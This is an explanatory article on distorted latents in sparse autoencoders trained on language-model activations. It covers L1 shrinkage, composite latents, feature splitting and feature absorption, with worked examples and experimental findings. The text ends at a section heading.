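# Warped latents in sparse autoencoders: features that represent distorted versions of a concept

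## What a latent should represent, and how it can be distorted

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those signals into human-readable parts called latents. Ideally, each latent represents one concept, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. Many latents appear to do this, but some represent distorted versions of the concept they seem to capture. For example, a hypothetical "US cities" latent might fire on Chicago, Boston, Phoenix and hundreds of other cities, but not on Detroit. Anyone who used it to find mentions of US cities would miss Detroit every time, and couldn't detect the gap by looking only at the cities it does catch. Researchers have found real latents with gaps of this kind.

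### Concepts as directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers called the token's activation. Later layers compute on the activation, and the last one turns the result into probabilities for the next token. An activation is a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

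*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts. It need not have a name in any human language. The working assumption behind SAEs is that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space. The activation for "Chicago" would then be a weighted sum of directions such as "US city" and "Midwest". Projecting the activation onto a direction would measure how much of the concept is present, and adding more of the direction would push the model's output towards the concept. Barez and colleagues treat this assumption as an approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

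Most directions don't line up with a single neuron (one number in the list). *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated concepts, so knowing that it fired reveals little about which concept is present.

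The usual explanation for why one neuron responds to many concepts is superposition, the storage of more concepts than the space has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrates it in small networks trained on synthetic data. A 500-dimensional space can hold only 500 exactly perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. If each concept is rare, few are present at once, and the overlaps between their directions cause little interference. However, each neuron's activation then depends on many of these directions.

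Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and polysemantic neurons don't prove it. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample in which a polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss without any superposition. A single on/off neuron has to help predict the next token in four equally common situations, each with its own correct answer. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model gets that one right and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in two of the situations, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69.

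### What an SAE computes

An SAE looks for the directions directly. Write $x$ for an activation. Latent number $i$ has an encoder part, which decides whether and how strongly it fires:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is a list of weights, the bias $b_i$ sets how good a match the latent requires, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the latents' directions $d_i$, each in proportion to how strongly its latent fired, plus a bias of its own:

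$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

So on "Chicago" a US cities latent might have an activation of 3, and the decoder would add three times the US cities direction to the rebuilt activation. (Some versions also subtract a bias from $x$ before encoding it.) Training adjusts all the weights and biases to make a loss small. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this one, averaged over many activations:

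$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalises activity so that only a few latents fire on any one input, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise halve every activation and double the length of every $d_i$, which would lower the penalty without changing the output.

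There are several ways to keep the number of active latents low:

- L1 SAEs penalise the sum of the activations, as above, which has the side effect of pushing every activation towards zero.
- TopK SAEs, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, scaled up to GPT-4, keep the $k$ largest activations on each input and set the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK SAEs apply that budget to a whole batch of inputs, so that, as *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains, complex inputs can use more latents than simple ones.
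- JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent and zero anything below it. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained them on L0, the average number of active latents, in place of the L1 penalty.

The resulting dictionaries can be very large. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues used up to about 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, with fewer than 300 active per token on average. The reconstructions from these SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

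These losses reward reconstructing the activation from few latents, and none of them contains a term for matching a concept. On "Detroit", the SAE can reconstruct the activation with the US cities latent at zero if another latent writes the missing part. Templeton and colleagues call their objective "only a proxy" for interpretability. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could do well on such a proxy by giving every possible activation its own latent. It would have zero error with one latent active at a time, but its dictionary would have no structure. Bricken and colleagues looked for a metric that would track quality the way test loss does elsewhere in machine learning, but found none satisfactory, so they used a mixture of measurements and reading the latents by eye.

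### Four ways to be wrong

The word "warped" comes from a March 2025 post by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team. They listed several reasons why SAEs fail to capture a model's true concepts, if models have true concepts, and one was that "latents can be warped in weird ways like feature absorption". *A is for Absorption* (2024) documents feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over a general latent's direction and the general latent doesn't activate on that case. The post doesn't define "warped", which is a loose label for several distinct faults. It helps to separate these faults by where they occur, because a latent can be sound in one respect and badly distorted in another.

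The most visible fault is firing at the wrong times, which is normally measured by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the concept is present. Recall is the share of the concept's appearances on which the latent fires. Suppose a text has 1,000 mentions of US cities, 20 of them Detroit, and the latent fires on the other 980 and nowhere else. Its precision is 100% and its overall recall is 98%, even though its recall on Detroit is zero.

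Bricken and colleagues could measure something close to this for an Arabic script latent, because a computer can recognise the script from its character codes. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. That share rose from 25% where the latent was barely active to 98% where it was strongly active, so its precision depends considerably on the activation threshold. The latent also missed some Arabic text. In a random sample, it did not fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", but another Arabic latent fired on exactly those examples.

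Most concepts have no such rule, so researchers often use a linear probe. They label a set of activations by hand or by machine, for example as "US city" or "not US city", and train a simple classifier that scores each activation as a weighted sum of its numbers. The scores provide a separate estimate of when the concept is present, and the weights give a direction to compare with the latent's. The probe is not a definitive reference, though, and Smith and colleagues raise the possibility that a successful probe captures a mix of many concepts and that the model has no single concept matching the label.

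A latent can also fire on the right tokens at the wrong strength. It might have half the activation it should on every city, or a high activation on New York and a very low one on Fresno for no good reason. This is harder to judge than a failure to fire, since nobody knows in advance what the right strength is. The Golden Gate Bridge latent that Templeton and colleagues studied fires strongly on the bridge and weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. They don't settle whether this is a fault in the SAE or whether the model itself uses strength to represent confidence or relatedness, which the latent tracks correctly.

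A latent's decoder direction can also be distorted. The encoder and decoder have separate weights, so a latent could detect US cities perfectly while its decoder direction pointed partly towards "sports teams", because the two often appear together. Every reconstructed activation for a US city would then include some of the sports direction, and steering the model with the latent would also push its output towards sports. Bricken and colleagues found that their latents were less interpretable at low activations, and suggested that a similar distortion could be the cause, with a latent lying at a slight angle to the one they would have liked to find.

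Last, the latent can have the wrong effect on the model, or no effect. The basic test is ablation, which means subtracting the latent's contribution $f_i(x)\,d_i$ from the activation, running the remaining layers, and seeing what changes. Ablating a faithful US cities latent on "Chicago," should make a US state less likely as the next word. When Bricken and colleagues ablated their Arabic latent, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text, and the only tokens it predicted better were punctuation marks that other scripts share. The opposite test is to force a latent on. Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its maximum activation, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

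These tests matter because SAE training never uses the model's output. A latent could track a pattern in the text that the model doesn't use, without increasing the loss. But the effects need careful interpretation. Bricken and colleagues compared two latents, from two separately trained models, that both fire on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE. Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their effects across the vocabulary were negatively correlated. This mismatch matters little because both latents strongly promote the full stop that comes next in a citation, and they differ only on tokens that were implausible anyway.

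### Names from the strongest examples

Training an SAE produces numbered latents without names. In 2023 and 2024, the common way to name a latent was to run a large amount of text through the model, collect the passages on which the latent fired most strongly, and look for what they had in common. Templeton and colleagues presented each latent with examples from its top 20 passages. When there were millions of latents, researchers had another language model read the passages and write a one-line explanation for each latent.

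Some researchers who used top examples already knew that these could mislead. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes neurons in an earlier language model whose top sentences suggested a simple concept in one collection of text and something else in another. Bricken and colleagues had also noticed that many polysemantic neurons seem to represent a single concept if one reads only their top examples. For their human ratings, they therefore divided each latent's activation range into 11 bands, from barely active to maximum, and had an annotator score samples from each band without knowing whether they came from a latent or a neuron. The latents scored far better than the neurons, but the lower bands fitted the proposed explanations less well than the upper ones.

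A latent's top examples leave out its weak firings, which include most of the odd ones. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that explanations written from a random sample of a latent's firings, including weak ones, predicted its activity significantly better in tests than explanations written only from its top examples.

The other is everything on which the latent does not fire. Reading examples about Chicago and Phoenix will not show that the latent misses Detroit, and neither will a random sample of its firings. Templeton and colleagues said they had no rigorous, scalable way to measure how reliably a latent fires on text that matches its description. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) later built one in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They had a language model write new passages resembling a latent's known examples, then checked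 whether the latent fired on them. Of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 (about 6%) fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. Flaws in the new passages don't seem to explain these failures, because human judges rated 79% of the passages that failed to trigger a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of real examples. The 6% figure may understate the problem, since the study had already discarded nearly four fifths of the latents it sampled because they were too rare to test or did not fire reliably on shortened versions of their own examples.

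A name that is too broad makes the problem worse. Gao and colleagues give the example of a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "fires on the word stop" covers all of those firings, so it scores highly on a metric that mostly rewards coverage, but it also wrongly predicts firings on every other "stop". The explanation "US cities" over-predicts in the same way, and one can describe the fault as a latent with poor recall or as a name with poor precision.

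Automated naming still works much like this. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) generates each latent's explanation from its ten highest-activating sentences. For the negative cases in scoring, it uses ten random sentences on which the latent doesn't activate, and these will hardly ever include one about Detroit.

### When one latent becomes several

When a wider SAE is trained on the same activations, several narrower latents often replace a broad one. Bricken and colleagues named this feature splitting. Their SAE with 512 latents had one for base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Templeton and colleagues found that a "San Francisco" latent in their SAE with 1 million latents split into two in the SAE with 4 million and eleven in the one with 34 million.

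Splitting isn't always a distortion. Of the three base64 latents, one fires mainly on letters and another on digits. Bricken and colleagues couldn't explain the third until they decoded the strings it fired on and found ordinary text. All three represent concepts that a person could have named, and the distinctions are useful to the model. For instance, a single-digit token suggests that the next token won't be a digit, because the tokenizer would have joined the two. Barez and colleagues note that splitting can even fix a latent that mixes meanings, as when a latent for every sense of "bank" splits into one for "investment bank" and one for "river bank". But splitting can also produce latents that detect only the word, regardless of its meaning.

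A split and a hole look alike if we examine only one latent. The letters latent has poor recall if we label it "base64", because it skips the digits, but nothing is wrong with it if we label it "letters in base64". To tell a split from a hole, we have to look at the neighbouring latents. *A is for Absorption* does this for latents that track a word's first letter by training a probe on the single best latent, then on the best two, and so on. A jump in accuracy when another latent is added indicates a split. Accuracy jumped clearly from one latent to two for words beginning with L, but barely rose for N.

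If a "US cities" latent no longer covers any Midwestern cities because a separate "Midwestern cities" latent does, it has split in this sense, and renaming it is enough. If it covers every US city except Detroit, the only accurate name is "US cities other than Detroit", which is unlikely to be a concept anyone was looking for.

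## Shrunken activations and invented combinations, 2023 to 2024

The SAEs of 2023 mostly used an L1 penalty, which increases in proportion to the latents' activations. Researchers soon traced two distortions to this penalty. The first is shrinkage, in which a latent's activation understates the strength of its concept. The second is the composite latent, which represents a combination such as "red triangle" even though red things and triangles also occur separately.

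### How an L1 penalty weakens activations

Suppose an activation contains a single concept with strength $a$, and the SAE has one latent whose decoder direction has length 1 and matches the concept exactly. If the latent fires with activation $z$, the reconstruction error is $(a-z)^2$ and the penalty is $\lambda z$, so training minimises

$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

The derivative is $-2(a-z) + \lambda$, and setting it to zero gives

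$$z = a - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

or $z = 0$ if that is negative, since a ReLU latent can't go below zero. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a concept of strength 1 comes out as 0.9, and a concept of strength 0.1 disappears. The latent could have reported the right value and reconstructed the activation perfectly, but this would have given a higher loss. Near $z = a$ the error curve is almost flat, so lowering $z$ slightly adds very little error, while the penalty falls by $\lambda$ for each unit.

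The amount lost is constant, so weaker concepts lose a larger share of their strength. A concept of strength 1 loses a tenth of it, and a concept of strength 0.2 loses half, so multiplying all the activations by a common factor won't restore them. Shrinkage also affects when a latent fires, because the latent doesn't fire for any concept weaker than $\lambda/2$.

Statisticians had known about this shrinkage for decades, and Gao and colleagues trace it to Tibshirani's 1996 paper on regression with an L1 penalty. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) credits Wright and Sharkey with raising awareness of it in SAEs. Wright and Sharkey called it feature suppression and measured it in Pythia-70M, a small open language model with six layers. In every layer but the last, the SAE's reconstructions were on average less than 90% as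 long as the original activations.

Their repair started from a trained SAE. They gave each latent an adjustable scaling factor, then trained those factors and the decoder with the penalty switched off. The encoder stayed frozen, so each latent fired on the same inputs as before. This lowered the reconstruction error by about 9% and undid about 24% of the damage to the model's predictions caused by replacing its activations with reconstructions. When they let the encoder train as well, far more latents fired on each token and the SAE was no longer sparse.

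One of their results doesn't fit the derivation above. The formula doesn't depend on how often a concept appears, but the latents that fired most often tended to need the largest corrections. The single-concept case is evidently too simple to predict which latents in a real SAE shrink most.

### Separating detection from strength

An SAE needs some pressure towards sparsity to determine which latents fire, but that pressure does nothing useful once a latent is on. In April 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced Gated SAEs, which split the encoder into two parts. The gate determines whether each latent fires, and the other part estimates how strongly. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate. The two parts share their directions but have separate scales and biases.

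One test for shrinkage compares the scale of a trained SAE's reconstructions with the best overall scale. A value of 1 means no bias, and a value below 1 means shrinkage. Gated SAEs scored about 1, while ordinary L1 SAEs scored below 1 and fell further as $\lambda$ increased.

Gated SAEs also needed only about half as many active latents to reach a similar quality of reconstruction. In a follow-up experiment on a one-layer model, the researchers tested how much of this improvement came from correcting the latents' strengths. They froze an ordinary SAE's encoder and decoder directions and learned a new scale and offset for each latent's strength. This removed the shrinkage but produced only a small part of the improvement, which suggests that the rest came from better directions and that the L1 penalty had been distorting the dictionary too. Rescaling a finished SAE can't fix that distortion.

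In a blind comparison of 342 latents from two models, raters judged the Gated latents slightly easier to understand, but the difference was not statistically conclusive (p = 0.06).

TopK SAEs drop the L1 penalty altogether. To test for shrinkage, Gao and colleagues kept the same latents active on each input, froze the decoder, and searched for the activations that minimised the reconstruction error. For ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, these activations were higher on average than the encoder's, but for TopK SAEs they were not. The search reduced the error in both cases, so TopK activations aren't exactly right either, but they aren't consistently too high or too low.

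JumpReLU SAEs keep a penalty but apply it to the number of active latents (L0), so an activation of 5 adds the same penalty as an activation of 0.5. Rajamanoharan and colleagues say they train on L0 directly partly to avoid shrinkage. Researchers still consider this problem when choosing an SAE. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of how language models reason, uses TopK SAEs specifically to avoid the bias from L1.

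### Shrinkage without a penalty

An SAE can still give the wrong feature strengths without a sparsity penalty. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified SAE that has no sparsity penalty, no biases, and the same weights in its encoder and decoder. They assume that the activation is a weighted sum of true features, which outnumber the dimensions and have directions that partly oppose one another. They derive an exact solution in which the SAE's directions match those of the true features, but even then the strengths can be wrong.

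In the first example, three true features share a two-dimensional space. The first lies along one dimension, and the second and third point in opposite directions along the other. Their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The second and third mostly cancel, leaving an activation of (0.5, 0.2). The SAE assigns the features strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the second feature appears weaker than the first, although it is the strongest of the three, and the third appears inactive.

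The SAE could not have determined the true strengths from its input, because strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would have produced exactly the same activation.

Their second example does expose a weakness in the SAE. Three directions point 120 degrees apart in a plane, with strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the SAE reports 0.3, 0 and 0. The three directions sum to zero, so the 0.3 they share cancels out and can't be recovered. But strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would rebuild the activation perfectly, and the SAE doesn't produce them. Its encoder computes each latent separately, and the opposing directions reduce the second latent's score to zero.

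Cui and colleagues also prove that the problem disappears when true features are so rare that practically no two occur together. Language-model SAEs usually have dozens of latents active on each token, so this case doesn't describe them. But overlaps can be much milder in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions than in a plane, so these examples don't show how much shrinkage overlaps cause in practice. As a remedy, the paper proposes giving less weight to reconstruction errors on the dimensions that mix the most concepts, which made the latents more interpretable in its experiments.

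### Why "red triangle" gets its own latent

An SAE could learn the wrong units even if its latents activated at the correct strengths. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a "red triangle" latent that replaces separate latents for "red" and "triangle". They credit the argument to a 2024 survey by Wattenberg and Viégas.

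The incentive to combine concepts follows from Pythagoras' theorem. Suppose a model represents "red" and "triangle" as perpendicular directions of length 1, and its activation for a red triangle is their sum. An SAE with a separate latent for each concept uses two latent activations of 1, so the L1 term is 2. The sum has length $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$, so one composite latent with a direction of length 1 along the diagonal can reconstruct it equally well with a latent activation of 1.41. This lowers the L1 term by 29%.

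The SAE makes this saving only if the other two latents stay silent on red triangles, which a simple encoder can arrange. Let $r$ and $t$ be the strengths of "red" and "triangle", each either 0 or 1. The three latents could then be

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(r - t), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(t - r), \qquad \sqrt{2}\;\mathrm{ReLU}(r + t - 1)$$

The first latent fires only on red things that aren't triangles, the second only on triangles that aren't red, and the third only on red triangles. Anyone who labelled the first latent "red" based on its examples would miss every red triangle, a gap similar to those feature absorption leaves.

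Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argued that composite latents can also displace real concepts. Suppose an SAE has only three latents, and its data contains two common concepts that often occur together and a third that is rare. The SAE could give each concept its own latent, or it could use the third latent for the combination of the two common concepts and leave out the rare one. The second option increases the reconstruction error when the rare concept appears but lowers the sparsity penalty when the common concepts appear together.

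With the earlier numbers ($\lambda = 0.2$ and all concepts at strength 1), a latent for the rare concept reduces the loss by 0.81 each time the concept appears, and the composite latent reduces it by about 0.11 each time the pair appears. The composite latent therefore reduces the total loss more if the pair is more than about seven and a half times as common as the rare concept. Concepts in ordinary text differ in frequency by far more than that.

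Till doubted that a wider SAE would solve the problem. It would have room for the rare concept, but the common concepts can occur together in many proportions, and each proportion could take up another latent. He suggested this explains much of feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues had found a latent for "the" in mathematical prose in a narrow SAE. In a wider one, they found separate latents for "the" in writing about complex analysis and "the" in writing about topology and abstract algebra. They suggested that wider SAEs might be approaching the model's true, very fine-grained concepts. On Till's account, the model might only have concepts for "the", mathematics and each topic, and the wider SAE just lists more of their combinations.

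The fixes for shrinkage don't remove the incentive to combine concepts into one latent. Replacing two active latents with one halves their contribution to an L0 penalty, and in a TopK SAE it lets another latent be active. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can represent every coloured shape with two active at a time, but nine latents, one for each combination, can do it with one.

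An SAE with a lower L0 hasn't necessarily divided the activation into more basic parts. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested hundreds of SAEs and found that in sparser ones, a few latents tended to account for a larger share of the total activation. The latents with the largest shares were also less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. They leave open whether tighter sparsity limits separate concepts more finely or just concentrate the activation in fewer latents.

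### Early tests of the argument

Till proposed adding a term to the loss that penalises similarity between decoder directions, since the direction for "red triangle" necessarily overlaps with the one for "red". A reader tried a version of this on an SAE with 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell only slightly, from 0.846 to 0.828, with about the same number of latents active. This suggests that the penalty does little harm to reconstruction, but it doesn't show that the latents became any less composite.

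Toy-model experiments in March 2024 tested whether SAEs learn composite latents from data with known true features. Every input combined one of two "x" features with one of two "y" features, and a small network compressed the four features into two dimensions. SAEs trained on the compressed data overwhelmingly learned the pairs. Changing the learning rate and the strength of the sparsity penalty didn't reliably prevent this, and neither did adding a term that penalised overlapping directions.

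Critics pointed out a flaw in the design. The network had stored the two x features in opposite directions along one axis and the two y features in opposite directions along the other. Since every input had one x feature and one y feature, the data varied most along the diagonals, which correspond to the pairs. Nothing in the SAE's training data indicated that the experimenters considered the axes to be the real features, and the pairs it found were arguably the natural description of the data. The lead experimenter accepted this criticism for the version in which both features in a pair always had equal strength.

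In another version of the experiment, 75% of the inputs contained a single feature, so the individual directions were plainly visible in the data. The SAEs found these directions more often than before, but still not consistently. This is stronger evidence for Till's argument, but it comes from a space with only two dimensions, where SAEs also often failed to reach the lowest achievable loss.

### Moving latents between SAEs

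Comparisons of SAEs of different widths provided evidence from real language models. Bussmann and Leask published the first results in 2024 in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, and Leask and colleagues extended them. They used eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and two SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

SAE stitching copies a latent from a wider SAE into a narrower one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the narrower SAE lacked. If the error rises, the narrower SAE already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

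The researchers sorted the latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They called a latent "novel" if its decoder direction had a similarity below about 0.7 (0.4 for Gemma) with every latent in the narrower SAE, and a "reconstruction latent" otherwise. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-narrowest GPT-2 SAE, 657 were novel compared with the SAE of width 768, and 628 of these lowered the error when added individually. One of them fires on "make sure", which has no close match in the narrower SAE. Of the 879 reconstruction latents, 598 raised the error. The other 281 lowered it, so the threshold is only a rough guide, and Bussmann and Leask call their choice of it somewhat arbitrary.

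The novel latents show that the narrower SAEs are incomplete. The reconstruction latents were more surprising, because some closely matched several latents in the narrower SAE at once. This suggests that they combine those latents, since a latent that had split off from a broader one should resemble only that one.

Leask and colleagues then tried to decompose such latents with a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder directions instead of a language model's activations. Their meta-SAE learned to reconstruct each of the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE from about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The rugby latent's meta-latents included sports, Ireland and words starting with R.

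To check these breakdowns, they gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the original latent from five options. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. But the four wrong options were random latents, so knowing the general topic would often have been enough to identify the original.

The meta-latents resembled the latents of ordinary narrow SAEs. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with its closest match from an ordinary SAE and retraining the encoder made the reconstructions only slightly worse. Much of the wide dictionary therefore seems to consist of combinations of things that narrower SAEs represent separately.

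Leask and colleagues conclude that narrow SAEs aren't complete, that the latents of wide SAEs often aren't atomic (indivisible), and that no single width gives both properties. They recommend trying several widths and choosing one to suit the task. They studied only two language models, and none of their SAEs had close to the millions of latents that Templeton and colleagues used. Matryoshka SAEs, a later design that trains nested dictionaries of increasing width, reduce the number of composite latents, but Martin-Linares and Ling note that some remain.

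### When the model has the combination too

The Einstein latent may be correct even though it can be broken into parts. A language model has to represent facts about Einstein that don't follow from "famous", "German" and "scientist", which describe Max Planck just as well. The model might therefore have a separate direction for Einstein that is partly aligned with the directions for science and Germany. An SAE that found this direction would be working correctly, and a meta-SAE could still break it into much the same parts. "Red triangle" is more plausibly an invented combination, since there is little to know about red triangles except that they are red and triangular.

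The meta-SAE left about 45% of the variance in the decoder directions unexplained. The geometry alone doesn't show whether some of that remainder is information specific to Einstein or whether it reflects the limit of about four meta-latents per direction.

Till suggested checking whether a composite latent's direction is roughly the sum of the directions for its parts. If it is, the latent adds nothing at that layer beyond its parts. If there is a remainder, the next step would be to ablate only that remainder on text about Einstein. If the model then got worse at recalling relativity, but not at discussing German scientists in general, it would be using a concept of Einstein. If its output barely changed, the remainder would more likely be noise.

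Changing the SAE's training data, but not the language model, would provide separate evidence. A purely composite latent only reduces the sparsity penalty, so separate latents should replace it once the combination becomes fairly uncommon in the data. A latent for a concept with its own direction should remain at much lower frequencies, because losing it would also increase the reconstruction error.

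## General latents that skip specific cases, 2024

When a specific concept never occurs without a general one, the specific concept is the child and the general one is the parent. For example, the word "short" is a child of "starts with S". In feature absorption, an SAE leaves the parent's latent inactive whenever the child is present. It can still reconstruct the activation perfectly, because the child's latent can supply both concepts' directions. *A is for Absorption* explained why training favours this and reported it in every language-model SAE tested.

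### A parent and a child in synthetic data

The simplest demonstration uses four true features with perpendicular directions of length 1 in a 50-dimensional space. Each feature has a strength of 1 whenever it is present. Feature 0 appears in 25% of inputs, and features 1, 2 and 3 appear in 5% each. The researchers trained an L1 SAE with four latents on 100 million of these inputs.

When the features appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four. Each latent fired on one true feature and wrote that feature's direction. The researchers then made feature 1 a child of feature 0. It still appeared in 5% of inputs, but only in inputs that also contained feature 0. The latents for features 2 and 3 stayed correct, and the other two became:

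| Latent | Fires when | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | feature 0 is present and feature 1 is absent | feature 0 |
| 1 | feature 1 is present | feature 0 + feature 1 |

Latent 0's decoder direction matches feature 0 exactly, but the latent does not fire when feature 1 is also present, because its encoder gives feature 1 a negative weight that cancels the contribution from feature 0. Latent 1 fires exactly when feature 1 is present, but its decoder direction does not match feature 1.

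### Why absorption lowers the loss

Call the parent's direction $p$ and the child's direction $c$. The proof in *A is for Absorption* compares a family of SAEs that differ in a single number $\delta$, which runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

| Latent | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | $p - \delta c$ | $p$ |
| Child | $c$ | $c + \delta p$ |

If the input contains only the parent, the parent latent has an activation of 1, the child latent stays at 0, and the reconstruction is $p$. If the input is $p + c$, the parent latent's activation is

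$$(p - \delta c)\cdot(p + c) = 1 - \delta$$

and the child latent's activation is 1. The reconstruction is then

$$(1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$$

So the reconstruction is perfect at every value of $\delta$, and only the sparsity term can tell these SAEs apart. The two activations sum to 1 when the parent appears alone and to $2 - \delta$ when both appear. If these cases make up shares $P_{\text{parent}}$ and $P_{\text{both}}$ of the data, the average L1 term is

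$$P_{\text{parent}} + P_{\text{both}}\,(2 - \delta)$$

which falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. In the toy data $P_{\text{parent}}$ is 0.20 and $P_{\text{both}}$ is 0.05, so full absorption lowers the term from 0.30 to 0.25.

This version of the proof slightly exaggerates the benefit because it lets the child's decoder direction grow from length 1 to length $\sqrt 2$ without increasing the penalty. Many SAE losses include this length in the penalty. The penalty on $p + c$ is then $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ increases from 0 to 1. This is the same reduction as for the "red triangle" latent. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove this for parents and children of any strength in *C²R*.

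As with composite latents, replacing the L1 penalty doesn't remove the incentive for absorption, because full absorption also reduces the number of active latents. *A is for Absorption* confirms this with a BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 true features, which showed clear absorption without an L1 term.

The proof doesn't show that training will find the fully absorbed solution, since it compares only SAEs of this one form. It also relies on the child feature never appearing without its parent. If it did, a fully absorbed child latent would still add the parent's direction to the reconstruction, increasing the error.

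When the researchers let feature 1 (the child) appear without feature 0 (the parent) in 5% of its occurrences, absorption became weaker but didn't go away. The parent latent's activation was 1.00 when the parent feature appeared alone and 0.67 when the child appeared too. The researchers called this partial absorption. Checking only whether the latent fires would not detect it.

Partial absorption also appeared when the parent always accompanied the child but varied in strength. An absorbing latent writes the parent and child in a fixed ratio, so the parent latent has to make up any difference. With both features at strength 1, the parent latent's activation was 0.22. It fell to 0.12 when the parent's strength was 0.90 and to zero at 0.75, even though the parent was still strongly present.

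### The missing word "short"

To look for absorption in a real model, the researchers studied how it represents a word's first letter, because the spelling settles whether the concept is present. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B and Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on the model's activations. Their prompts listed some words with their first letters and ended with a new word whose first letter the model had to give. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the new word's token, then looked for the latent whose encoder direction best matched the probe. Usually one or two latents matched clearly better than the rest.

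None of the SAEs matched the probes on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. First-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and the reverse in SAEs with a high L0.

Latent 6510, in a layer 3 SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, is a fairly good "starts with S" detector, with an F1 of 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short", even though the probe classifies "short" as an S word and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 fires instead, and it responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word.

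Latent 1085 doesn't look much like a first-letter latent, because its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it activates about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on the words that activate it, so the two latents add about the same amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

The researchers then tested whether the model used this contribution. They measured the model's raw score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back into the activation so that inserting the SAE didn't change the output. Ablating latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by less than 0.5.

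Latent 1085 presumably carries other information about the word, so this ablation alone doesn't show that the "starts with S" part was responsible. When they removed the component of the latent's decoder direction that lay along the probe and repeated the ablation, the large effect disappeared. The model had represented "short" as an S word and used that information to answer, but the SAE had assigned it to the wrong latent.

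In a related experiment, the researchers tried to change the model's answer by setting the latent for the correct letter to zero and raising the latent for a randomly chosen letter to its usual activation. In the best SAEs from layers 7 to 9, this had a substantial effect on average, but it changed the answer completely for some words and not at all for others. Latents that fail to activate on certain words, as latent 6510 does, would produce this pattern, although the researchers didn't trace the individual failures to absorption.

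### Counting absorbed cases

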